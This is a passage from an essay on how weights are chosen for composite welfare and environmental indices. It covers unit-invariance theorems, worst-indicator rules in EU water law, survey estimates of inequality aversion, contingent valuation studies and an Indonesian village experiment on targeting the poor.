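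The general result concerns indicators that have a true zero but no common unit, so that an analyst may rescale each one separately. Suppose the index should change smoothly, without jumps, and rise whenever any indicator improves, and suppose all the values are above zero. Then the only rankings that survive every change of units are those given by

*x*₁^*a*₁ × *x*₂^*a*₂ × … × *x*ₙ^*a*ₙ

where the *x*'s are the indicators and the exponents *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are positive numbers.

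Suppose that in one basin, doubling the fish exactly makes up for halving the clarity. An analyst can make any other basin's figures look like this one's by changing the units. If units must not matter, the same trade has to be fair in every basin, however many fish it starts with. A product of powers allows trades in fixed proportions like this one.

Official data can produce the same reversal as the two basins. Welsch takes Dutch figures for two kinds of pollution, sulphur dioxide and phosphorus. Between 1980 and 1985, the first fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, and the second rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. Their average fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have declined. But phosphorus is a pollutant here because it over-fertilises water, and analysts can equally well measure it by the amount of nitrogen that would have the same effect. The phosphorus figures then become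 3,060 and 3,100, and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which is the equal-weight product, falls whichever unit is used for phosphorus.

An analyst can legitimately add different substances when they share a physical effect that scientists can measure. In the Dutch figures, a kiloton of phosphorus over-fertilises water about as much as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so an analyst can use that ratio to add the two and adjust the weights whenever the units change. Similar ratios exist for greenhouse gases. Fish and water clarity have no such effect in common unless someone first defines one.

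Temperature is harder to combine with other indicators than fish abundance is, because its zero is arbitrary. If each indicator has its own arbitrary zero and unit, the only rankings that stay the same when those zeros and units change are ones that use a single indicator and ignore the rest. The same is true if an index mixes temperature with pollutant loads, as some water-quality indices do. An agency could avoid this by measuring how far the water is below the temperature that kills trout, which gives a true zero, but it would have to justify choosing trout.

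### The exponent is still open

The two basins now have an index that does not depend on units, but their ranking still depends on the exponents. If the exponent on fish rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the exponent on clarity falls to 0.2, A scores about 2.17 and B about 2.90, so B ranks higher even though the data are the same and the formula passes the same test.

B has twice as many fish as A, and A's water is 3.75 times as clear as B's. If *a* is the exponent on fish and 1 − *a* the exponent on clarity, the basins tie when 2^*a* = 3.75^(1 − *a*), which gives *a* ≈ 0.66, and B ranks higher only above that value. One per cent more fish makes up for about one per cent less clarity when *a* is 0.5, and for about four per cent less when *a* is 0.8. Both values of *a* satisfy Ebert and Welsch's conditions, and Welsch says that he takes the weights as given. The weights might come from experts or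 from asking the public, but the theorem cannot determine them.

The form of the rule also has a drawback. With equal exponents, doubling the clarity makes up for halving the fish, even if only a few fish are left. When the last one dies, the index drops to zero and stays there however clear the water becomes. An ecologist may well think that clearer water cannot replace fish in a nearly empty river. Welsch acknowledges this tension between keeping the index independent of units and assuming realistically what can replace what, but points out that the ordinary average is worse, because a large enough gain in one indicator can make up for any loss in another.

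Many analysts try to avoid the issue by putting all indicators on a common scale before adding them, for example by dividing each figure by the best value in the sample. A then scores 2/4 + 3/3 = 1.5, and B scores 4/4 + 0.8/3 ≈ 1.27, so A is ahead. Adding a third basin with a fish biomass of 4 and a clarity of 12 lowers A's score to 0.75 and B's to about 1.07, so B overtakes A although neither river has changed. Dividing by a fixed target would prevent this, but choosing the target amounts to choosing the weight. A stricter clarity target makes each metre of clarity count for less, because each metre is a smaller fraction of the target.

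According to *Purely analytic composites* (2026), earlier research established that indicators on standardised scales do not necessarily influence an index in proportion to their stated weights, partly because some indicators are correlated. The paper offers an algebraic correction that makes each indicator's influence match its stated weight, which is useful once somebody has justified the weights. These problems also affect indices that policymakers use. *Measuring the immeasurable* surveys such indices for sustainability and concludes that they fail fundamental scientific requirements and are close to useless for policy advice.

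### Random weights in a planning benchmark

If people cannot agree on the weights, one could draw many sets at random and see which option usually wins. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a benchmark that does this. The benchmark simulates economies with 150 sectors and scores a computational planner and two kinds of market on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, rights violations, environmental burden and administrative cost. The total loss is a weighted sum, *L* = *w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*₁₁*c*₁₁, and lower is better.

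The planner's average loss was 0.10 in the ten main simulated economies, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets. The planner beat that market under all 25 sets of weights the program drew, both in these economies and in five more used as a check. Fernández Salguero then ran a hundred more economies with a hundred sets of weights, and the planner again won in every economy.

He nevertheless warns against reading this as evidence for planning. One of his reasons is that the eleven losses have arbitrary scales, and nothing justifies treating one point of corruption as equal to one point of price volatility. Drawing the weights at random does not solve this, because the scales still affect how much each loss tends to count. Suppose one loss can vary between 0 and 1 and another only between 0 and 0.05, and the program splits the total weight between them at random, with every split equally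 likely. At their worst values, the second loss outweighs the first in fewer than one draw in twenty. If both ranged from 0 to 1, it would do so in half the draws.

The other problems are in the losses. The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no weight on rights could count against the planner. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, while the planner set a supply target for every sector. The planner's advantage is present in every draw, so adding more draws cannot correct it.

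### Rankings that hold under all reasonable weights

A more careful response is to report only the rankings that hold under all reasonable weights and leave the other pairs unranked. If everyone accepts that the exponent on fish should be between 0.3 and 0.6, basin A comes first whatever the exact figure. If the reasonable range is 0.5 to 0.8, there is no verdict. If any exponent from 0 to 1 is allowed, one basin ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both indicators and better on one. This is the Pareto principle applied to indicators instead of people, and it leaves most real choices unranked for the same reason.

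Fernández Salguero recommends showing which weights favour which option, instead of counting wins among random draws. Because the benchmark's total loss is a weighted sum, an analyst could calculate exactly where the verdict changes. For the two basins, the possible weights range from 0 to 1 and the verdict changes at about 0.66, so readers can see which side their own weights fall on. I think this is the most useful of the replies because it shows what people would have to disagree about for the decision to change.

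Somebody still has to decide which weights are reasonable. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) tries 13 ways of combining five indicators for ten fictitious countries. One method lets each country use the weights that give it the best score. Without limits, a rich country that pollutes heavily could give its environmental indicators no weight and rank first. The review therefore requires the two environmental indicators to carry at least half the total weight and every indicator at least 5%. Those limits are probably sensible, but they are value judgements. In a weighted sum, a range of weights also has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales.

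Agreement under all weights also depends on the list of indicators. The planner's victory shows that such agreement can mean little if the losses favour one side from the start. For cases where no index passes the test of units, Welsch suggests a looser version, computing many indices with different formulas and reporting how often conditions improve. He describes the result as a sort of likelihood, but it is hard to see it as a probability because adding five more variants of one formula would change it without adding any information about the river.

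### Floors that may not be traded away

Weighted sums and products both let a large enough gain in one thing make up for a loss of another, at least as long as some of the second remains. Many people reject this for basic needs, rights or the survival of a fish population. Fernández Salguero suggests that if rights are constraints, an evaluator should first discard every outcome that violates them and then compare the rest. For the basins, a floor of 1 metre on water clarity rules out B however many fish it has. B is still ruled out if the agency converts both the floor and the data to centimetres.

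The theory does not set the height of the floor. If the floor were 0.7, B would pass. Biologists may be able to find the water clarity below which a species stops breeding, but that does not settle whether society may ever trade the species away. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes an account of value in which gains elsewhere cannot compensate for crossing critical thresholds. Ruan leaves the thresholds, baselines and decision procedure open, and argues that they should be chosen before the formulas are written so that the formulas do not hide those choices.

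The fictitious countries show how much the result depends on which indicators have a minimum score. In one of their methods, da Silva Vieira and colleagues excluded any country that scored below 0.2 on either environmental indicator, on a scale from 0 to 1. This removed country C, which scored 0 on both. The exact minimum hardly mattered here, because the next-lowest environmental score was 0.48. Setting minimums only for the environmental indicators mattered much more, because it let country I pass with scores of 0 on life expectancy, education and income.

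Floors can also conflict. If a floor of 3 for fish is added to the floor of 1 for clarity, neither basin is acceptable. A damaged river may have no available plan that meets every floor, and then someone has to decide which floor to relax. Almost every plan also has some chance of breaching a floor in a dry year, so a planner who refuses any risk of a breach may have no plan left to choose. Someone therefore has to set an acceptable probability of failure, which the axioms do not supply.

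### The worst-indicator rule in European water law

The European Union's 2000 Water Framework Directive goes further than a floor. It sorts the ecological status of rivers and lakes into five classes: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. Roughly speaking, a water body gets the lowest class that any of its biological or physico-chemical elements receives. If the fish are in good condition but the aquatic plants are poor, the status is poor. Water managers call this rule "one out, all out". Scores for farm animals sometimes use a milder version, in which good results only partly make up for bad ones.

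The worst-indicator rule seems to need no weights. It has some support from ecology, where Liebig's law of the minimum holds that the scarcest essential nutrient limits a crop's growth. It also keeps a high average from hiding a disastrous score on one indicator. Among the fictitious countries, C has two zeros but a higher average than J (0.47 against 0.44). The rule ranks J higher because J's lowest score is 0.19 and C's is 0. However, Liebig's law is about several inputs to one result, the plant's growth. To apply it to a basin, someone would have to name a single result that depends on both the fish and the clarity of the water.

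The rule fails the test of units when it is applied to raw measurements. The lowest number is 2 for basin A and 0.8 for basin B, so A comes first. If clarity is measured in a unit ten times smaller, the lowest numbers become 2 and 4, so B comes first. The Directive avoids this by turning measurements into classes before comparing them. Classes are a kind of grade, and using shared grades is a known way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking options by their middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Ranking options by their lowest grade also meets them, which is easy to check.

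This works because grades contain the comparison that Arrow left out. When officials class both the fish and the plants in a river as "good", they treat the two as equally satisfactory. Under the Directive, they compare most biological elements with what they would expect in nearly undisturbed water, and experts decide how large a departure still counts as good. Suppose river A has moderate fish and high clarity, while river B has high fish and poor clarity. Since the lowest grade sets the overall class, A is moderate and B is poor. If the boundary is moved so that B's clarity counts as good, B becomes good and overtakes A. The class boundaries therefore affect the ranking much as weights do in a sum.

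The rule's result also depends heavily on how many elements the agency tests and how accurately. Suppose every element in a river is in good condition, but each test has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a lower class. Because a single error is enough to downgrade the river, it gets the wrong class 10% of the time with one test and about 65% of the time with ten independent tests. An agency that adds tests to be thorough could therefore report that its rivers are getting worse when nothing in the water has changed.

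## Surveys and deliberation that ask people for the weights

If neither axioms nor data can supply the weights, an agency can ask people for them. The most direct survey covers only human welfare, so everyone whose welfare counts could in principle answer it. Surveys about nature are older and far more numerous, but they have had more problems.

### How much a point of life satisfaction is worth

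For *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) surveyed 2,068 UK adults through the polling company YouGov. Respondents first rated their satisfaction with their own lives from 0 to 10 and read how the rest of the country answers this question. They then rated how important it is to raise someone else's score by one point from different starting scores. The survey set the importance of the step from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents used a slider to rate each of the seven higher steps from 0 to 100.

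| Step | Median answer | Curve with *α* = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (set by the survey) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

The curve in the last column comes from a standard family of welfare functions,

*S* = (*U*₁^(1 − *α*) + … + *U*ₙ^(1 − *α*)) / (1 − *α*)

where *U*ᵢ is the life satisfaction of person *i*, and *α* measures how strongly the function favours people with low scores. A small gain for someone at level *U* raises *S* in proportion to *U*^(−*α*). Layard and Oparina estimated *α* at 0.48. A point for someone at 2 then has a weight of 2^(−0.48) ≈ 0.72 and a point for someone at 8 has a weight of 8^(−0.48) ≈ 0.37, so the point at the lower level counts about 1.9 times as much.

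With *α* = 0, both points would count equally, as in the sum rule. With *α* = 1, the point at the lower level would count four times as much, and as *α* grows without limit, the function approaches the lowest-score rule. Using an *α* of 0.48 is close to adding up the square roots of everyone's scores. When the curve is scaled to equal 100 at the lowest step, it matches the median answers well at both ends but is up to 10 points too low in the middle.

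These weights can change a decision. In Layard and Oparina's illustration, two policies cost the same, but one raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and the other raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Helping the 1,500 scores higher in a simple count of points, but helping the 1,000 scores higher, by 100,000 to 75,000, when the points are weighted by the median answers.

The calculation assumes that a point is the same size everywhere on the scale and for everyone. Layard and Oparina cite some support for equal spacing, such as the finding that people who answer twice are about equally inconsistent at every level, and they accept that comparisons between people are imperfect. The value of *α* also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the survey had numbered the same eleven levels from 1 to 11, *α* would have to be about 0.61 to give the same ratio of 1.9 between the same two people. An agency therefore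 can't apply this survey's 0.48 to fish, or even to a different questionnaire about people.

### What a median settles

Whether the estimate is precise enough depends on the decision. Suppose the scores in the dam example are life-satisfaction scores: 10, 8 and 1 with the large dam, 7, 6 and 4 with the smaller dam, and 5 each with no dam. The large dam comes first if *α* is below about 0.41, and the smaller dam comes first above that. (Building no dam wins only at values above 4.)

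The smaller dam wins when *α* is 0.48, but other defensible ways to treat the same slider answers give different values. The 0.48 estimate leaves out the step from 2 to 3 because the researchers had set it themselves. Including it lowers *α* to 0.39, and the large dam wins. The estimate also leaves out 353 answers of zero. Keeping them gives 0.42, which only just favours the smaller dam. Fitting the mean instead of the median gives 0.62.

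Respondents also disagree with each other, and the medians of different groups fall on both sides of the threshold.

| Group | *α* | Plan that comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Own life satisfaction of 3 or 4 | 0.57 | Smaller dam |
| Own life satisfaction of 10 | 0.14 | Large dam |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 0.55 | Smaller dam |
| Aged 55 or over | 0.36 | Large dam |
| Men | 0.49 | Smaller dam |
| Women | 0.38 | Large dam |

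Individuals differ more than these groups do. The mean is higher than the median because some respondents are far more averse to inequality than the typical one. In a smaller experiment, *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics*, 115 British adults divided scarce health resources between two groups. Nearly all (98.7%) gave up some total health to help the worse-off group, but they differed on the form of the function. The most common type, which maximised a total, accounted for only 39.2%.

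Some of the disagreement in Layard and Oparina's survey is probably due to confusion. Asked whether the questions had made sense, 21% of respondents answered "not at all". Their *α* was −0.10, because they tended to give every step much the same importance. Among those who said the questions made complete sense, *α* was 0.61. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. But people with more education found the questions clearer, so dropping the confused answers also gives them more say over the weights.

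However, a sample as satisfied as the UK population would probably have given a lower *α*, because the most satisfied respondents were the least averse to inequality. According to the figures given to respondents, about one person in 20 in the UK scores 4 or less and around a quarter score 9 or 10. In the sample, 20% scored 4 or less and only 10% scored 9 or 10.

Layard and Oparina chose the median partly on the principle that the median voter's view should be decisive. The argument for this is good when people are choosing only one number. If everyone has a favourite *α* and likes other values less the further they are from it, the median favourite can't lose a majority vote against any other value. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and here the rankings are restricted. The argument weakens when people must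 set several weights together, say for fish, clear water and farm income, because majority preferences can then form a cycle, as they did with the three pollutants.

Even when people vote on only one number, the fairness of the vote is a reason to accept the result but does not make the number correct. Layard and Oparina themselves call the choice an ethical question with no scientific answer. A median also does not reflect how much each voter has at stake. In the dam example, the fisher has the most to lose, but her vote on *α* counts the same as everyone else's.

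The way of asking can matter more than the choice between mean and median. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, offered 300 people in the UK gambles between levels of life satisfaction instead of sliders. Layard and Oparina compared this survey with their own by setting the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100 in both. Moving someone from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their survey, but between about 2 and 13 in the gambles, depending on how the analyst combines individual answers. Research on income shows a similar gap, and estimates are higher when people compare whole societies than when they judge a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one. Nobody has an independent measure of the public's true *α* that could show which method comes closer.

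### Asking what people would pay for nature

Most surveys about nature ask people to value it in money. In a contingent valuation survey, the researcher describes a change, such as a cleaner river, and a way of paying for it, such as a higher tax. Respondents then say how much their household would pay, or whether it would pay a stated sum. The method is called "contingent" because the answers depend on the scenario described. The amounts people would pay serve as weights, so if the average household would pay $20 for more fish and $10 for clearer water, the increase in fish gets twice the weight.

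Governments use the method widely, according to the OECD, but it remains controversial after thousands of studies. In 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman, a critic of the method since the 1990s, called it "hopeless".

Much of the criticism concerns how little the answers depend on the amount of nature at stake. The best-known example is in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). After its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired this team because it expected the authorities to use a contingent valuation survey in their claim for damages. The company therefore stood to gain if the method failed. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon did not influence what they studied or how.

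The researchers asked 1,205 shoppers in two Georgia malls about covering ponds of waste oil with wire nets to keep migratory waterfowl from landing there and dying. Each shopper received one of three questionnaires at random, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

| Birds saved | Mean offer | Median offer | Mean offer per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
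| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The differences between the three sets of offers were not statistically significant. People may reasonably care less about each additional bird, so a falling amount per bird is not necessarily a problem. But these answers gave no evidence that people valued the last 180,000 birds. An analyst would calculate a weight per bird about 90 times as high from the smallest version as from the largest.

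Defenders of contingent valuation readily concede that surveys can produce such results, but dispute that they are general, according to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, another version of the same reply to the critics, counts more than 30 tests of this with separate samples, although the critics had suggested there were few besides their own. More recent tests have not always been clear. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and the results of their main analysis were ambiguous.

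Passing such a test is also not enough to show that a survey can supply usable weights. With a large enough sample, offers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 would differ significantly, and the survey would count as sensitive to scope. The amount per bird would still depend almost entirely on how many birds the researcher chose to ask about.

### People who will not name a price

In the bird survey, 17% of respondents gave no number. Another 8% answered zero but gave reasons that showed they objected to the exercise, such as that the oil companies should pay. Researchers call these protest responses and usually remove them. According to *Long-term evolution of preferences for conservation projects in the Seto Inland Sea*, a study from Japan, they averaged about 18% of answers in earlier work and reached 59%.

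Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people about paying for better farm animal welfare and questioned all of them about their reasons, including those who had offered money. By their definitions, 32% were protesting. They found no sign that irrationality or a lack of understanding explained the protests, and a large share of the protesters had moral reasons. Some protesters had offered money, so surveys that question only the people who answer zero will miss them.

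Suppose a survey respondent believes that farmers owe hens decent housing whatever shoppers will pay. If the analyst removes her answer, the weights come only from people who accept putting a price on that housing. If the analyst records a zero, the respondent appears not to care about hens. Frey and Pirscher say it is undecided which treatment distorts the results more. Both would also be wrong for a person who regards a river as an ancestor, because neither records the belief that price shouldn't decide the matter.

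In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 55% of 645 respondents did not want to contribute to a fund for threatened birds, and 37% of those who declined said they could not afford to. The study counted these refusals as true zero values. That is correct for measuring willingness to pay, but using the results to set weights would treat poor people as placing no value on the birds. A fishing community with little cash could lose its river this way without ever being asked how much the river matters to it.

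### Valuing after discussion

Deliberative valuation is meant to improve on these surveys by having a group learn about the issue and discuss it before anyone names an amount. *Going along with the crowd?* (Vargas and Díaz, 2017) describes two motives for this. Some researchers think people have no settled preferences about unfamiliar things, and expect information and time to make their answers more reliable. Others want citizens to give each other reasons and work out what is best for everyone. Both aims fail if members merely conform to the group, or if discussion pushes them further in the direction they already leaned.

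Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues (2016) followed the same people through several rounds in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values*. Divers and sea anglers in the UK first stated online how much they would give as a one-off donation to protect hypothetical marine sites. A few months later, they attended workshops of about four hours. After 40 minutes learning about marine life and government plans, they stated their own donations again, then agreed or voted on a "fair price" to ask of divers and anglers. Next they told stories about places that mattered to them, discussed their life principles, and repeated both tasks for other sites.

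| Stage | Question | Change from the online survey |
|---|---|---|
| After information | Own donation | Little difference |
| After information | Fair price, set as a group | 35% lower |
| After stories and values | Own donation | 18% lower |
| After stories and values | Fair price, set as a group | 51% lower |

Facts about the sea barely changed how much people offered to donate, so learning them does not explain why offers later fell. Talking about values might explain it, but participants had also helped set a group price well below their earlier offers before they named their own donations for the last time, and this could have lowered their final offers. Kenter and colleagues switched to different sites to limit this effect, but participants may still have been influenced by what had seemed a normal amount for the earlier sites. The study had no comparison group that answered the questions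 again without attending a workshop, so it can't separate the effects of reflection, pressure and the passage of time.

The fair price also measures something different from the donation, because a person may gladly give £20 and still think it unfair to ask £20 of every angler. *Examining ecosystem services and disservices through deliberative socio-cultural valuation*, a study of the benefits and nuisances of a park, asked the same question before and after discussion and found no differences in the values people assigned, but several values changed when participants had to consider future generations. According to the study, discussion often leads people to switch from speaking for themselves to speaking for a group, and this switch changes the values they assign. This fits the large drops in the fair prices, but it does not explain why the divers and anglers also lowered their own donations.

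Kenter and colleagues compared the amounts with participants' reports of what marine sites do for their own well-being, such as clearing their heads or giving them a sense of belonging. Few studies compare prices with anything but other prices. The group prices matched these reports more closely than the online answers did, and the researchers suggest that shared values may therefore reflect welfare better. The comparison rests on 52 people, because the researchers excluded 45% of the 95 who had completed both phases on account of protest responses. The old problem of quantity also remained, since the hypothetical sites ranged from 1 to 1,000 square kilometres but size had no significant effect on the amounts in the analysis of all five rounds together.

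Colombia's government planned to dredge the Meta River for shipping, and Vargas and Díaz asked fishermen there how much they would pay through their electricity bills to compensate for damaged habitat. The 100 men who answered alone offered $3.23 on average, while another 55 who answered after discussing the project in six groups offered $6.09. After a further round of discussion, only four of the 55 changed their amounts.

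Vargas and Díaz tested for group pressure in several ways. If discussion had exaggerated an existing leaning, fishermen should have started out more generous than other people, but residents of river towns offered almost the same as the fishermen who answered alone ($3.34). They also randomly sorted the fishermen who answered alone into artificial groups. If real groups had pressured their members to conform, answers within them should have been more alike than answers within the artificial groups, but the difference was not significant.

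This is mildly reassuring, but a test with six groups could easily miss moderate pressure. The two samples may also have differed from the start. A fishermen's association invited the men who joined the discussions, while the researchers found the others through personal referrals. Men who turn up to an association's meeting about the river may care more about it, which may explain some of the extra $2.86.

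Who speaks matters as well as who attends. Vargas and Díaz warn that the ability to speak up in a group may be as unevenly spread as the ability to pay. Organisers can also give people very little time to speak. *Data on Europe-wide public preferences for plankton-based ecosystem services and marine biodiversity* documents a recent series of workshops across Europe on plankton and marine life, in which discussion took 30 minutes of a two-hour programme.

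### How few valuations reach a decision

The broadest evidence on how researchers use these methods comes from the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), a body through which governments commission reviews of research on nature. For its 2022 assessment of values, experts identified some 79,000 valuation studies and examined 1,163 in depth. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) report in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* that 44% of valuation studies involved stakeholders, mostly by having them provide data. 2% of studies consulted them on the findings, and 1% involved them at every step. Of the studies examined in depth, 0.6% described any measure to counter unequal power among the participants.

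Of the five choices behind a welfare function, stakeholders have usually contributed some information to one, the weights, and researchers have settled the rest. For example, the fishermen in Vargas and Díaz's study chose neither the compensation plan nor the indicators for judging whether it worked.

Fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report that anyone used their results in a decision. The true share may be higher, because a paper can appear before officials act and researchers seldom follow up. Expressing values in money does not seem to help, since Pascual and colleagues found that economic valuations were not used significantly more often than others.

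A survey of people can only show the weights that people assign. When the respondents are also the people whose welfare is being measured, as in Layard and Oparina's case, a government could adopt the weights and later ask whether people are more satisfied. The waterfowl in the Exxon study could not be surveyed, so even a perfectly reliable answer would have measured only human concern for them. Surveys about cage-free eggs likewise measure only human concern for hens. The same limit applies when a panel of experts weights indicators for farm animals.

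Testing whether a river or an animal does better under surveyed weights requires using them in a decision and measuring the result, ideally against a similar place where officials decided another way. Pascual and colleagues link respect for the values of Indigenous peoples and local communities to more forest cover, larger species populations and better livelihoods, but their evidence concerns whose views and authority count in decisions and does not test questionnaire weights. On the Meta, the project was at such an early stage that Vargas and Díaz could not tell the fishermen how much damage to expect or how much restoration it would need, so the $6.09 is a price for an unknown amount of habitat.

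## Village experiments that compare community rankings with measured consumption

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages that tested what happens when communities set the weights. In late 2008 and early 2009, Indonesia's statistics bureau and a team of economists gave out small sums of cash and chose at random how each village would select the recipients. This let them compare villages that differed, on average, only in who set the weights.

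The government had a practical reason to take part. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money in the government's national cash programme had gone to households that were not poor, and that the programme had missed 47% of the poor. More than 2,000 village officials had refused to cooperate because of anger over the lists.

### Three ways to draw up a list

About a third of the villages used a formula called a proxy means test, which predicts a household's consumption from things that are hard to hide. Officials picked 49 indicators, such as roof type, motorbike ownership and the household head's schooling. They used existing surveys to estimate how strongly each indicator predicts consumption per person, and used these estimates as the weights in the formula. On average, the indicators accounted for 48% of the variation in consumption. Enumerators collected the data door to door, and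 the households with the lowest predicted consumption got the money.

Another third held a meeting. A facilitator spent 15 minutes helping villagers list what distinguishes poor households from rich ones, then hung a string from wall to wall with one end marked "poorest". He held up two cards, each naming a household, asked which household was better off, and pinned the cards to the string. He then added the remaining cards one at a time. This took 1.7 hours on average for villages (in fact neighbourhoods within villages) of about 54 households. The villagers therefore chose the indicators, the weights and the way to combine them, while the government decided how many households would be paid.

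In the remaining villages, people held the same meeting, but enumerators then used the formula to make the final selection from the households ranked poorest. This hybrid was meant to stop local leaders from steering the money to their friends.

Under all three methods, about 30% of households received a single payment of roughly $3, a little more than a labourer earns in a day.

### Errors against the two-dollar line

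A survey company measured consumption in 5,756 households before anyone in the villages had heard of the programme. Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. They counted it as an error if a poor household got nothing or a better-off household got the money.

| Households | Error with formula | Error with community ranking | Error with hybrid |
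|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Very poor | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Near poor | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Middle income | 23% | 30% | 28% |
| Rich | 13% | 16% | 15% |

The formula did better overall, though the three-point gap is significant only at the 10% level. Most of the gap comes from households near the poverty line, where a mistake matters least. Each method selected people with about the same average consumption. In a simulation of a larger programme paying about $10 a month, the formula would have cut the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% and community ranking to 32.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

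A government that cares only about consumption would have reason to prefer the formula, but not to trust it very much, because all three methods missed almost half of the very poor.

### Leaders and complaints

Favouritism by village leaders towards their families does not seem to explain the extra errors. To test for it, the researchers limited half of the meetings, again chosen at random, to at most seven people whom the village head had invited. The error rate was about the same as in the open meetings. Leaders and their relatives were also about seven percentage points less likely to get the money under community ranking than under the formula.

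Three dollars is a small incentive to manipulate the process, however, and Alatas and colleagues leave open whether leaders would learn to do so over time. The economist Trachtman describes the later evidence as mixed. Leaders in Indonesia captured some benefits, with a fairly small effect on who received them, and leaders in Malawi did so without making the selection less accurate.

Villagers preferred community ranking to the formula. Complaint boxes collected an average of 1.7 complaints per village under the formula and 0.6 under community ranking. The share of village heads who thought the method appropriate was 57% under the formula and 94% under community ranking. In a follow-up survey, villagers in the community-ranking villages wanted to add fewer households to the list and remove fewer from it than those in the formula villages. The hybrid left ordinary villagers no more satisfied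 than the formula did, even though it also included a meeting.

Taking part in person does not explain villagers' satisfaction, which was just as high where only a few invited people had attended. Villagers may have agreed more with the list, or they may simply have liked knowing that local people drew it up. Only greater agreement would be evidence that the list tracked welfare well.

### How villagers ranked each other

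If the villagers were not favouring leaders, they may have been ranking households by something other than consumption. Alatas and colleagues also asked a sample of households to rank one another privately and to place themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. They then calculated how closely each village's final ranking correlated with these answers, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

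| Compared with | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Village head's private ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The neighbours' private rankings are a weak check on the meetings because both drew on the same people's opinions. The self-ratings are more informative because each household knows its own circumstances. They too agreed more with the meetings than with the formula.

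To find out what villagers gave weight to, the researchers scored each village's households from 0 (poorest) to 1 (richest), following the order that the village's method had produced. They then estimated how a household's score depended on its measured consumption per person and on other traits. If villagers had looked only at consumption, and the survey had measured it perfectly, the other traits would have made no difference.

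| Trait | Effect on position, formula | Effect on position, community ranking | Equivalent change in consumption, community ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headed by a widow | +0.01 | −0.11 | 42% lower |
| Twice as many members | −0.02 | +0.11 | 72% higher |
| Belongs or is related to leaders | +0.06 | +0.05 | 30% higher |
| All savings in a bank, not none | +0.12 | +0.10 | 69% higher |
| Ethnic minority | +0.01 | −0.05 | 23% lower |

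The last column shows the effects as weights. In the community villages, a household's position rose by 0.197 for each unit of the logarithm of consumption and was 0.108 lower if a widow headed the household. Dividing 0.108 by 0.197 gives 0.55, and e^(−0.55) is about 0.58, so villagers ranked a widow's household level with an otherwise similar household that consumed 42% less.

Both the community ranking and the formula place leaders' relatives and people with bank accounts as richer than their measured consumption. The formula doesn't use villagers' judgements, so these two effects probably don't come from a special local idea of poverty. More likely, the survey caught some of these households in a month when they were spending less than usual.

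Only the villagers adjusted for widowhood and family size. The adjustment for family size makes sense because eight people can share a roof and a stove more cheaply per head than four can, which a ranking by consumption per person ignores. Villagers treated doubling a household's members, at the same consumption per person, as equivalent to 72% more consumption. This is closer to the 100% implied by ranking households by total consumption than to the zero implied by ranking them by consumption per person.

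These estimates can't show *why* villagers ranked widows lower. An earlier version of the study, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010), in *Targeting the Poor*, writes the two sides' aims as different welfare functions:

- government: *U*ᵍ = Σ *λ*ᵢᵍ *u*ᵢᵍ(*c*)
- community: *U*ᶜ = Σ *λ*ᵢᶜ *u*ᵢᶜ(*c*, *X*)

Here *c* is consumption, *X* stands for other traits, *u*ᵢ is the welfare of household *i* and *λ*ᵢ is its weight. Villagers may believe that a widow is worse off than a married man who consumes the same amount (a difference in *u*), or that she is equally well off but has a stronger claim to help (a difference in *λ*). They would put her card in the same place on the string in either case.

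### A mistake or a different idea of poverty

The extra errors may mean that villagers tried to find the households with the lowest consumption and failed, or that they found the households that were worst off in a sense that consumption doesn't measure.

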